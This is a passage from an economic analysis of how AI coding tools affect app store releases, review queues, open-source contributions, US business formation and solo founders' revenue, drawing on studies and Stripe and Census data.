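| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Roughly flat | Small rise (under 100 downloads) |
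| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as it was before | 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

Google Play's increase followed a long decline from more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, so the number that reached ten ratings fell only if releases grew by less than half. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimate that launches in January 2026 were 54.8% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, about as many new apps reached ten ratings as before (1.548 × 14/21 = 1.03). If the share stayed at 14% for the whole first quarter, when launches rose 84%, the number was about 23% higher. The extra apps did not displace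 the successful ones, but very few of them succeeded.

### Weak products, scarce attention or too little time

Demirer and colleagues offer several explanations for these results and cannot choose between them.

The new apps may be worse. A developer still has to test an app, polish it and change it in response to users, and AI may help less with this than with writing code. Cheaper development also leads people to build apps that nobody would have paid a programmer to make. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected more than 371,000 submissions in 2025 for copying other apps, being spam or misleading users. Some milder cases presumably got through.

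Good apps may also go unnoticed. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 2.17 million apps in the store. In an average week, only about 164,000 of them, or one in 13, appeared in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches.

Limited attention alone does not explain why the combined use of new apps stayed flat. New apps compete with more than two million old ones as well as with each other. If they had been as good and as easy to find as before, doubling their number should have increased their combined use, even if total app use was fixed. Either the extra apps were weaker, or the places where people notice new apps, such as charts and recommendations, can feature only so many.

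The third possibility is that people need more time. Demirer and colleagues' data end in early 2026, about a year after the first widely used coding agents came out. A developer may need several versions to make something people want, and users may take months to hear about it. Downloads were flat in the third quarter, half a year after those data end, which weakens this explanation a little. But flat downloads don't show whether new apps have begun to replace old ones.

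Weak products should improve as models do and as makers gain experience. But if the problem is users' limited attention, better tools will mostly divide the same number of users among more makers, as happened to the hypothetical accountant whose programs lost users to her colleagues'.

### Whether the new apps suit people better

People might gain from new apps without using apps more, for example by replacing a general fitness app with one designed for wheelchair users. Demirer and colleagues argue that their data rule out this kind of gain, as well as new hits and a "long tail" of niche products. They argue that many small audiences would have added up to a larger total, and that better-suited apps would have attracted enough users to pass the thresholds.

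Treating every app with fewer than ten ratings as a failure goes too far. An app might do exactly what eight nurses at one clinic need, yet even if all eight rated it, it would count as having almost no audience. Most users never rate an app. If one in 100 does, an app needs about 1,000 users to reach ten ratings, so one with 500 satisfied users would probably count as a failure too.

Such apps would not show up in the flat totals either. Google Play gained about 18,000 extra new apps a month. If eight people downloaded each one, that would add 144,000 downloads to a monthly total in the hundreds of millions, an increase of less than 0.1%.

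The data also leave out software that never enters a store. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this gap for programs that companies use internally. Tools built by non-specialists are often left out too. Apps made with Lovable or Base44 usually run on the web, and Apple, in its *App Review Guidelines*, advises anyone who only wants to show an app to family and friends to distribute it some other way.

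But the flat totals do rule out large gains from apps in these stores. If each of those 144,000 users gained $50 a year from an app that suited them, the yearly benefit from one month's new apps would be $7.2 million, while people spend $45 billion inside apps every quarter. Niche apps could matter a great deal to their makers and few users but make almost no difference to the market as a whole.

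### Books, images and games

Other markets have already had to take in a flood of cheap new products, and some of them offer better measures of value.

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from between 80,000 and 100,000 in 2020 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-written text. The average new book sold less and received fewer and lower ratings, but the number of books with a modest readership rose because there were so many more books.

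Reimers and Waldfogel then used a model of how people choose among competing titles to estimate how much readers gained. They found that AI books only modestly raised *consumer surplus*, the value that buyers get beyond the price they pay. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, put the gain at 7% for 2025. Both versions found a benefit, but the revision suggests that its size is uncertain.

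They also found that most of the difference in use between AI books and others came from who wrote them, since people who published with AI tended to attract fewer readers anyway. Authors who were already publishing released additional books with AI while keeping up their output without it. This supports the idea that easier production draws in weaker projects, and it gives less reason to blame the AI text itself for the lower use.

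Readers buy some AI-written books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) tested the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon for AI writing and matched them to daily sales up to June 2026. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books that were more than a quarter AI-written made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, but they sold on a commercial scale.

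Novels may have more room for newcomers than apps do. Someone who finishes a thriller often wants another, but someone with a working calendar app has little reason to look for a second.

Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied stock images, which designers and publishers buy ready-made. They compared sales and production before and after AI images arrived, using an unaffected group to account for other trends. AI images displaced images made without AI and reduced production of them, but the quality and variety of what people bought rose. Buyers therefore gained while some existing producers lost, which total sales would not show.

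Independent games are the closest comparison to apps. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) reports that annual releases on Steam, the main store for PC games, rose from 9,654 in 2020 to more than 20,000 in 2025. Only about 300 titles, roughly 1.5% of a year's releases, earned more than $1 million. Much of the growth came before capable coding agents, and the paper does not attribute it to AI.

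They also checked player reviews for a sample of games whose makers had disclosed using AI. The median game had 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. Players who review a game have usually chosen to buy it, so the reviews are weak evidence about the games that everyone ignored. Madanamootoo also co-founded an AI platform for game developers. Still, if the games that find players are about as good as other games, lack of attention probably explains some of the failures.

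### The queue at the App Store

Apple's reviewers check updates as well as new apps. They handled 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or 175,000 a week, and rejected 23%. In June 2026 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, put submissions at well over 1,000 an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines* (2026), which is at least 168,000 a week. By October the average had reached 378,000 a week, more than twice the 2025 level, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026).

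A shortage of reviewers quickly produces a long wait. If 168,000 submissions arrive each week and reviewers can handle 120,000, the backlog grows by 48,000 a week and reaches 192,000 after four weeks. A submission that joins the end of the queue then waits 192,000 ÷ 120,000 = 1.6 weeks, or about 11 days. Hiring reduces the backlog slowly, because even if capacity rose to 180,000 a week, reviewers would clear only 12,000 more submissions than arrived, and the backlog would last another 16 weeks.

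The order of the queue matters as much as its length. Apple now gives priority to updates of existing apps. Suppose 100,000 of the weekly submissions are updates and 68,000 are new apps, and review capacity is still 120,000.

| After four weeks | One queue for everything | Updates first |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions waiting | 192,000 | 192,000, all of them new apps |
| Wait for an update | 11 days | None |
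| Wait for a new app that joins now | 11 days | 67 days |

The second wait is so long because only 20,000 reviews a week remain for new apps. The average wait for all submissions that reviewers finish in the fourth week would still be only about three days, because most are updates that didn't wait. The capacity of 120,000 reviews a week and the split between updates and new apps are assumptions. Apple's actual capacity is evidently far higher, since it handles 378,000 a week.

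This could reconcile two seemingly conflicting accounts of App Store review times. In March 2026 developers reported waiting seven to 30 days instead of the usual one or two, according to The Next Web. In October small game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that some approvals took several weeks. Apple denied in the spring that reviews were getting slower. In October it said they took an average of 1.5 days, or 14 hours for minor updates, but accepted that some new apps take longer. One mid-sized studio had seen no change in reviews of a game that had been in the store for five years.

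The studios were anonymous, and people with complaints are more likely to contact a reporter. But the pattern is what we would expect if updates got priority, and it favours established firms. A company with a popular app can fix it within a day, while a newcomer may wait weeks to publish anything.

The studios saw no similar slowdown at Google Play. Google may review apps faster, but it has also had a smaller surge, and it still has only about half as many new apps as in mid-2020.

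### Rules against apps that change after review

Apple has also clashed with the makers of app-building tools. Rule 2.5.2 of its guidelines forbids apps to fetch or run new code that adds features or changes what the app does. An app-building tool does this whenever a user describes a program on a phone and runs it there, since the program is new code that no reviewer has seen.

In March 2026 developers reported that Apple had blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, two app builders, on these grounds. Apple removed a third, Anything, on 30 March after refusing its updates since December. Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, had offered to show users' programs in a web browser instead of running them inside the app, but Apple rejected that version too, according to The Next Web.

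Apple said it was enforcing an existing rule and not singling out vibe coding. The rule helps protect users. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator, and then changed to commit fraud. In October 2026 it tightened its guidelines again to deal with such apps, as Mendes reported in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (2026). But Apple also has a commercial interest in the rule, because it takes 15% to 30% of many purchases inside apps, and programs that run outside its review could escape that commission.

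The rule limits non-specialists less than it may seem. They can still use Replit on a computer, publish to the web, or submit a finished app for review, but they lose the convenience of making and running an app on the same phone.

A change that Apple made in June may matter more to small makers. In crowded categories such as timers, wallpaper and dating, Apple now accepts new apps only if they offer something meaningfully different, and it may remove existing apps that their makers do not improve or that fail to attract customers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). A timer that suits eight people perfectly could be removed, because the rule, like the ten-rating threshold, treats a small audience as a sign of low value.

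### Volunteers and academics

Apple can hire reviewers, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have no obligation to read code from strangers. A contributor used to spend hours writing a change that a maintainer could check in minutes. With an AI agent, the contributor may spend less time than the maintainer.

Some maintainers have responded by discouraging or refusing outside contributions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026 because so many were poor and AI-written, yet still took time to check. The same month, the drawing-software company tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, argued that outside code has little value once writing code is the easy part, and that outsiders help more by reporting problems and discussing what to build.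 In February GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators.

This hurts newcomers, because people without credentials have long used open source contributions to show their skill, and a project closed to outside contributors excludes even the careful ones.

Researchers face the same problem with papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set experimental rules for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

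The last two editions drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665. Submissions doubled despite the rules, though they might have grown even more without them. The five-paper limit restrains only the few authors who would have submitted more. The video is a better filter because it takes little time for authors who understand their proof but is awkward for those who don't.

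### Remedies

A gatekeeper can shorten a queue by checking faster or by discouraging weak submissions. Apple is doing both, and each has a drawback for honest newcomers.

AI review directly increases the number of apps a store can check. As of the spring, Apple still had a person review every submission, with AI tools to help. Software can compare an app with thousands of others or find code that has changed since the last version, which leaves people more time for judgement. It can also catch mistakes before an app is submitted. In Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a solo developer who builds with AI tools logged 13 App Store rejections, seven of them over the listing's name, wording or pictures. An agent with a checklist could find many of these listing problems.

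But automated checks also make mistakes. Small studios complained to Mobilegamer.biz about seemingly automatic rejections based on wrong conclusions, such as treating a common game mechanic as copying. Suppose that 77% of Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions deserve approval, the share it approved in 2025. If the system wrongly rejected 1% of those, about 2,900 acceptable submissions would fail each week. IBTimes UK noted that Apple has not published its error rate. Wrong rejections also lengthen the queue, because developers resubmit their apps unchanged.

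Fees discourage people who submit many products and expect little from each. Apple charges developers a flat $99 a year, so publishing more apps costs nothing extra. Steam has charged $100 per game since 2017, yet its annual releases more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. A fee high enough to deter spam would also deter honest people with little money, since Steam's current fee is already a month's income for a worker who earns $100 a month.

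A refundable deposit would be fairer. If a store kept a $20 deposit only when it rejected a submission, someone with a 23% chance of rejection would pay $4.60 on average, and a spammer with a 90% chance would pay $18. But people would also lose their deposits when the store rejected submissions by mistake, so the store would need a quick and honest appeal process.

Limits on the number of submissions work only if people can't open more accounts, so they depend on identity checks. Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2025 and rejected 138,000 applications to join. Google uses a different test, which requires an individual with a new personal account to keep 12 people in a closed trial for 14 days before publishing on Google Play. This rule held up one of Caddora's releases in October. The test is easy for a person with many friends, but someone who makes an app for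 eight colleagues has to find four more testers. Because the rule applies to personal accounts, it burdens the individuals whom AI tools are supposed to help.

Open-source projects have tried screening new contributors through personal trust. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a system in which an established contributor has to vouch for a new one. This filters out most automated submissions, but it favours people who already know someone on the project.

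None of these remedies gives users more time. Some theoretical computer scientists have instead tried to reduce the reward for publishing more. Lance Fortnow described in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) how a group of faculty asked hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward. An app store cannot ask customers to limit how many of a developer's apps they consider.

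Better recommendations could help new apps get attention. In June Apple introduced collections of apps chosen for each user's interests and behaviour, which could in principle help an app for wheelchair users reach the people it suits. But such systems learn mostly from what people have already downloaded and used, and a new app with eight users gives them very little data.

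## Are more people starting firms alone, and do they earn more?

Most new businesses don't make apps, and those that do can also sell outside app stores. Business registrations are a broader measure of how many people are trying to earn money on their own, and payment companies' records give some idea of how much they take in.

### From a tax number to a working business

In the United States, anyone who wants to hire staff or form a company normally needs an employer identification number from the tax authority. The Census Bureau counts most applications for these numbers. Its *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) show 534,947 applications in September 2026 and 501,609 in October, a fall of about 6%. October was still the seventh month in a row above 500,000 (Duprey, 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*).

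Counts of new businesses based on applications include people who apply and never trade. They also include people who only want some extra work. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, gives the example of a home health aide who earns $20 an hour at an agency and applies for an employer identification number so that she can see private clients at weekends. The counts also miss some people, since an American who works alone under their own name can often use a social security number instead.

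The Census Bureau sorts applications by how likely they are to lead to a business with a payroll. Its "high-propensity" group includes corporations, applicants who say they are hiring, and firms in industries such as restaurants, where new businesses usually need staff.

| October 2026, seasonally adjusted | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 501,609 | 100% |
| Likely to hire ("high-propensity") | 144,314 | 29% |
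| Gave a date for first paying wages | 34,131 | 7% |
| Projected to have a payroll within a year | 27,867 | 6% |

The last row is a forecast. Nordqvist (2026), in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*, explains that it groups firms by the month they applied, so a firm that applied in May and hired its first worker in October counts in May's group. Allowing two years instead of one raises the share only a little. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) projected that 5.6% of applications filed in June would lead to firms with employees within one year, and 7.7% within two.

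The Bureau knows the one-year outcomes only for people who applied up to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. For everyone since, it forecasts outcomes with a statistical model based on how applicants with similar forms behaved in the past. If founders with AI now hire less than similar founders used to, the forecast is too high, and nobody will know by how much until the actual outcomes are available.

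### Growth among people who don't plan to hire

The next table gives average monthly business applications. The totals come from Duprey and from *Business Applications* (2026), a series in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The middle column averages the monthly figures in FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026), and the last column is the difference between the two.

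| Period | All | Likely to hire | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 292,000 | 111,000 | 182,000 |
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 297,000 |
| 2022 | 424,000 | 143,000 | 280,000 |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 303,000 |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 291,000 |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 329,000 |
| January–October 2026 | 528,000 | 147,000 | 381,000 |

The last column has more than doubled since 2018–2019, but over half of that growth had happened by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI can therefore explain at most the growth after 2021, nearly all of which came after 2024.

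Nasdaq (2026), the stock exchange company, attributes this later rise to AI. It found that applications from one-person businesses had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from businesses likely to hire had stayed largely flat, according to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from technology, finance and professional services, where firms use AI most. "One-person" is approximate because the Census Bureau does not track such firms separately, as 凤凰网科技 noted. The category means applicants who are unlikely to hire soon, so it would also include three partners with no staff.

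Applications from businesses likely to hire were 6% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, though still 4% lower than in 2023. Comparing single months can be misleading. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America Institute finding that these applications rose 15.1% in the year to January 2026, but January 2025 was unusually weak. In the year to February, the rise was under 6%.

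Hiring plans have fallen much more clearly. Between January and October 2026, about 366,000 applicants gave a planned date for paying wages, according to FRED's *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026). That was 16% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest total for those months since the series began in 2004. The figure was 778,000 in 2006, and most of the decline since then came around the financial crisis, long before founders had AI.

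Some of the new solo applicants were probably already in business. Axios reported that changes in tax policy had pushed people who sell on Etsy and eBay to register formally. The monthly figures by industry are consistent with this. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), retail applications fell by 30% in February, or about 32,000, which more than accounts for the drop of about 31,000 in total applications. A change in the cost of building a business probably wouldn't cause such a sudden drop. In January 2026, the Bureau also stopped counting online sellers as likely to hire and revised earlier years to match, so these sellers now add to the last column of the table.

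More people are registering to work for themselves, but few seem to have made a business their main job. Wink reports that full-time owners have stayed at about 6.1% of working Americans. Many of the applicants are probably earning extra money alongside a job, as the home health aide does.

### How much of this is due to AI

The timing fits AI less well than Nasdaq suggests. Monthly applications rose by a third between January and September 2025, from 385,555 to 513,819, but January was 11% below the 2024 average. Between September 2025 and September 2026 they rose only 4%, although coding agents improved most in that period, after the turning point that Karpathy dates to December 2025. People may take months to act on a new tool, but most of the increase came before the best agents, so the application figures are weak evidence that agents caused it.

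Duprey, who considers AI the most likely cause, also mentions economic insecurity. Consumer confidence in October 2026 was as low as it usually is in recessions, although unemployment was only 4.1%. People who fear losing their jobs have a reason to set up a second income, with or without AI.

A better test is whether applications grew more in industries where AI is more useful. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared 19 broad sectors of the American economy between October 2022 and March 2026. He used an index of AI exposure that scores each occupation by how far the abilities it needs overlap with what AI can do, then averages the scores over the jobs in each sector. The scores run from about −2 for agriculture to +2 for finance. One unit is roughly the difference between wholesale trade and education. The line that best fits the data is

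growth in applications (%) = 13.2 + 15.0 × exposure

One more unit of exposure therefore goes with about 15 percentage points more growth. The table compares the line with actual growth in six of the sectors.

| Sector | Exposure | Growth on the fitted line | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 44% | 7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | 39% | 46% |
| Management of companies | 1.70 | 39% | 95% |
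| Information | 1.11 | 30% | 38% |
| Construction | −1.10 | −3% | 7% |
| Agriculture | −2.00 | −17% | −17% |

Exposure accounts for 41% of the variation between sectors. Finance, the most exposed sector, hardly grew. Management of companies grew the most, but it gets only about 6,000 applications a month and counts as much in this calculation as retail, which gets 77,000. When Gallacher gave larger sectors more weight, the slope fell to 12 points and remained statistically significant. With only 19 sectors, a few unusual ones can change the result a lot.

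A stronger objection is that remote work could explain the growth. Sectors where people work at computers are the most exposed to AI and the easiest to run from home, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.91. When Gallacher included both measures, the AI effect fell to 11 points, with a margin of error far larger than the effect. He then repeated the analysis with 82 narrower sectors. Remote work was still associated with much faster growth, while the AI effect became negative (−7 points) and statistically insignificant.

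Gallacher replies that the capacity for remote work is almost a by-product of exposure to AI, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect he wants to measure. He also found that exposed and unexposed broad sectors had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, but among narrower sectors, the exposed ones had already pulled ahead during the pandemic, when remote work spread. He shows that these data cannot separate the effects of AI and remote work, but he gives no reason to favor AI as the explanation. The exposure index also measures what AI could do in a sector, not who uses it.

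Gallacher's results bear on hiring too. If founders are using AI instead of early employees, the share of applicants who plan to pay wages should have fallen most in exposed sectors. He fitted a similar line for those applicants:

growth in applications with planned wages (%) = −27.6 + 10.9 × exposure

The two lines together imply that the share planning to pay wages fell by 34% in professional services (0.91 ÷ 1.39 = 0.66) and by 38% in construction. AI can do much of the work in professional services but little in construction, so the similar falls suggest that something other than AI probably explains most of the decline. The information sector may be an exception. 凤凰网科技 reports a Bank of America economist's finding that information companies had both the fastest growth in applications over the past year, nearly 45%, and the steepest fall in the share planning to hire.

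Evidence from China suggests that AI has modestly increased the number of new firms. Cai and colleagues used company registrations up to 2024 to compare places with more and fewer people skilled in AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. They attributed 6.0% of new firms to AI, and all of the increase came from small firms. That estimate would be too high if places with more AI skills also drew more investment and public subsidy in those years. But the data end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so the effect may since have grown.

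AI has probably encouraged some people to start firms, but the pandemic, tax rules and remote work have also affected the numbers. No study has yet separated these effects well enough to estimate how many people started firms because of AI.

### What solo founders earn

Registrations don't show income. The best recent figures on solo founding come from Stripe, an online payments company whose Atlas service helps founders set up companies. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that a record 63% of the C corporations (the form investors usually prefer) set up through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026 had a single founder. Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, found a similar trend at a lower level, with solo founders starting about 24% of new companies in 2019 and about 36% in the first half of 2025.

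Median revenue in the first six months of a solo founder's company was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the 90th percentile was 19% higher. Four years ago, a founder at the 90th percentile took in about 34 times as much as the median founder, compared with 61 times in 2025.

Most of this widening took place in a single year. If the median fell by 23% while the top decile rose by 19%, the ratio grew by a factor of 1.19 ÷ 0.77 = 1.55. It must therefore have been about 39.5 in 2024, after rising from 34 over the previous years.

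The median can fall without anyone earning less. Suppose five founders start companies one year and take in $100, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $30,000. The median is $1,000. The next year, five similar founders take in the same amounts, but two more people, who would not have started a company without AI, take in $200 and $770. The median falls 23% to $770, even though nobody is worse off and the two newcomers have income they would not otherwise have had.

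It takes very few newcomers to cause such a fall, because founders' revenues are so spread out. Assume that the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve, a common approximation for incomes and company sizes. On a bell curve, the top decile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so a ratio of 39.5 gives a standard deviation of

ln 39.5 ÷ 1.28 = 2.87

A fall of 23% is then ln 0.77 ÷ 2.87, or −0.09 standard deviations, a tiny step. Of 100 founders in 2024, 46.4 already earned less than the new median. If *n* newcomers all earned less than that too, the new median falls in the right place when

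46.4 + *n* = (100 + *n*) ÷ 2

which gives *n* = 7.2. An increase of about 7% in the number of founders, all of them weak sellers, would be enough.

But weak newcomers cannot explain the rise at the top. Adding them makes the top tenth larger, so it includes more of the original founders and is easier to get into. By the same calculation, the top-decile level should have fallen by about 11%, but it rose by 19%. So either the strongest founders sold more than their predecessors, or more strong founders started alone instead of with partners.

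Stripe did not publish the number of founders in each year or their revenue in dollars, so its figures can't show how much of the fall in the median came from newcomers. Four kinds of data would help:

- The number of founders each year. If it did not grow, newcomers can't be the explanation.
- The number who pass a fixed amount, such as $10,000 in six months. Weak newcomers lower the share who pass it but leave the number unchanged.
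- Founders' earlier experience. If people with the same background earn less than in previous years, conditions have become harder.
- The revenue of slightly older companies. If it falls as newcomers arrive, the newcomers are taking customers from them.

Stripe reports that the number of solo founders who earn more than $100,000 a year has grown by a third since 2022. According to figures cited by 凤凰网科技, the number of one-person firms on Stripe with revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and 2025, to several thousand, and the number with revenue above $10 million tripled. These counts make it unlikely that founders at the top are doing worse, but they don't measure what the typical founder earns. Some of the growth may also come from firms that switched to Stripe from other payment companies.

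Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that any business with revenue above a certain threshold had employees, and reclassified it as an employer (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, *The age of the solopreneur*, 2026). Official counts of solo firms from before the change therefore leave out the high earners, and comparing them with later counts would exaggerate the growth in high-earning solo firms.

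These figures all measure revenue, which differs from leverage in income because it leaves out costs and hours worked. Broca's AI bills exceeded what many of his customers paid him, and Stripe does not know how many hours the founders who use it work. A founder who takes in 23% less over six months but works half as many hours has gained leverage.

### Solo founders against teams

Stripe also found that solo companies brought in more revenue than teams at first, but by month 24 the top-decile team was taking in 53% more than the top-decile solo founder. Outside investment did not explain the difference, but among companies without it, the best 1% of teams earned only 5% more than the best 1% of solo founders.

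The comparison uses revenue per company, but individual leverage depends on revenue per founder. Two founders who share 53% more revenue each have 0.77 times as much as a solo founder (1.53 ÷ 2), so at this level the solo founder is ahead per person, before costs. If three founders share it, each has about half as much as the solo founder. The comparison also covers only the top tenth of each group, and Stripe gave no figures for the median team, so a typical person deciding whether to look for a partner can't learn much from it.

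### Why AI narrows gaps at work

Studies of employees have mostly found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, although ratios such as 61 to 1 suggest the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them a tool that suggested replies during chats. The number of problems resolved per hour rose by about 15% on average, by about 30% for new and less skilled agents, and hardly at all for the best agents. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half finished faster and wrote better, and ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

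In both studies, someone else had already decided what work needed doing. A customer arrives with a question that the company knows has a good answer, and the tool has learned from the agents who answer best. It passes their knowledge on to the other agents, but the best agents gain little because they already had it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of AI depended on the task. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group product-development tasks that GPT-4 could do well. With AI, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so consultants using it had to know enough to reject a convincing answer. They were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without AI.

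### Why founders differ

Running a business mostly means dealing with problems that nobody has defined in advance. Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on such problems in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. For five months, half of them could ask an AI mentor for business advice through WhatsApp, while the others received an ordinary business guide. The mentor ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than today's.

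On average, the AI mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did 15% to 20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses were doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. Both groups used the mentor. In an exploratory analysis of the chat logs, the researchers concluded that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems.

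The trial is the strongest evidence on who gains, because it assigned the mentor at random. It is also old, and a better model might give better advice on hard problems or ask more questions before answering. But owners would still have to choose which advice to follow before seeing whether it works, and a better model can't easily fix that. Stronger owners probably know which suggestions suit their local customers. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, in which novices at a task did worst, is consistent with this.

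Domain expertise may also affect what founders choose to sell, since people who have worked in an industry are better placed to know what its businesses will pay for. Stripe found that by month 24 the median solo founder who sold to businesses took in more than four times as much as the median one who sold to consumers. Stripe did not test whether expertise explains this gap, and it has reason to publish encouraging patterns because it sells services to founders.

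### Markets where a few people earn most of the money

Even if AI made founders more equal in skill, it might not make them more equal in income. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few comedians, musicians and authors earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. His explanation requires that buyers prefer one excellent product to several mediocre ones, and that a seller can serve more buyers without much more work. A novelist meets the second condition because writing a book for a million readers takes no longer than writing it for a thousand, but a surgeon doesn't because each operation takes hours.

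Software has met the second condition for decades, but a person working alone could not take full advantage of it because one person can handle only so many customer questions, refund requests and fault reports. AI has relaxed that limit. According to 凤凰网科技, Broca's tools handle email, customer questions, subscriptions and refunds, and Polsia gained 10,000 paying customers within a few months.

This can widen the gap in income while the gap in quality narrows, as an invented example shows. Founders A and B sell similar programs at the same price to a market of 1,000 customers. A's program has a quality of 10, and B's has a quality of 8. Suppose customers are fairly sensitive to quality, so that the ratio of A's customers to B's equals the ratio of their programs' qualities raised to the power 10. Without AI, each founder can support only 500 customers.

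| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A's program | 10 | 10 |
| Quality of B's program | 8 | 9.5 |
| Customers each founder can support | 500 | No limit |
| A's customers | 500 | 625 |
| B's customers | 500 | 375 |

Without AI, most customers would choose founder A's program, but A can't serve them all, so half of the customers go to founder B and they earn the same. With AI, B's program is almost as good as A's (9.5 against 10), but A can now serve everyone who prefers A's program. A therefore gets (10 ÷ 9.5)^10 = 1.67 times as many customers as B, and B loses a quarter of its customers.

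This result depends on the limit on how many customers each founder can serve. Without that limit, A would have had (10 ÷ 8)^10 = 9.3 times as many customers as B before AI, and the improvement in B's program would have cut the ratio to 1.67, so AI would have narrowed the gap. Whether AI narrows the gap in a real market depends on how much a founder's limited time was holding back the better product, which differs between a program that needs little support and one whose customers need constant help.

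Stripe's data suggest that reach may matter to solo founders' success. In their first month, top-decile solo founders sold to an average of 10 countries, compared with three for median founders. By month 24, they were selling to 40 countries outside the United States, compared with six. But a popular product attracts foreign customers whatever its founder does, so wide reach may be a result of success as well as a cause.

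Among solo startups founded in 2022 and 2023 that had at least two years of revenue, those whose product depends on an AI model for its main function took in almost twice as much as the others. The advantage ran from about the middle of the revenue distribution to the 95th percentile, while the top 1% of each group earned nearly the same, so the extra revenue did not all go to a few of the highest earners. The figures cover only companies that lasted two years, though, and they compare companies by what they sell, so they don't show whether founders who build with AI earn more.

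Larger small businesses also seem to be growing faster than smaller ones. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* cites a survey in which firms with revenue above $1 million grew by 13.7% on average, while those below $150,000 grew by 0.6%. The survey did not isolate the effect of AI, and firms that have grown quickly are more likely to be large when surveyed.

Rosen's theory does not apply to everyone who starts a firm alone. The home health aide can see only one client at a time, however good she is, so AI might save her some paperwork but can't multiply her income. Many small businesses in Kenya face similar limits, so the gap that opened between the owners there probably came from differences in judgement, and better advice could narrow it. Better advice would do less for the founder of a good app that competes with a slightly better one, because all the customers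 can choose the better app.

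## Do smaller teams escape the costs of coordination?

On Stripe, the best teams took in more money than the best solo founders, but less per founder. Working with other people evidently has benefits as well as drawbacks, and economists and software engineers have studied both for decades. Their theories help to show when AI should make teams smaller. They also give a reason to doubt that smaller teams escape the drawbacks, because even a person who works alone has to deal with other people's products.

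### Why firms and teams exist

In principle, people could coordinate all their work through prices. Someone who wanted a program could hire a designer for an hour, then a programmer for a day, and negotiate each job separately. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that people set up firms instead because using the market has a cost. Buyers have to discover the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, often before they know exactly what they will need. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

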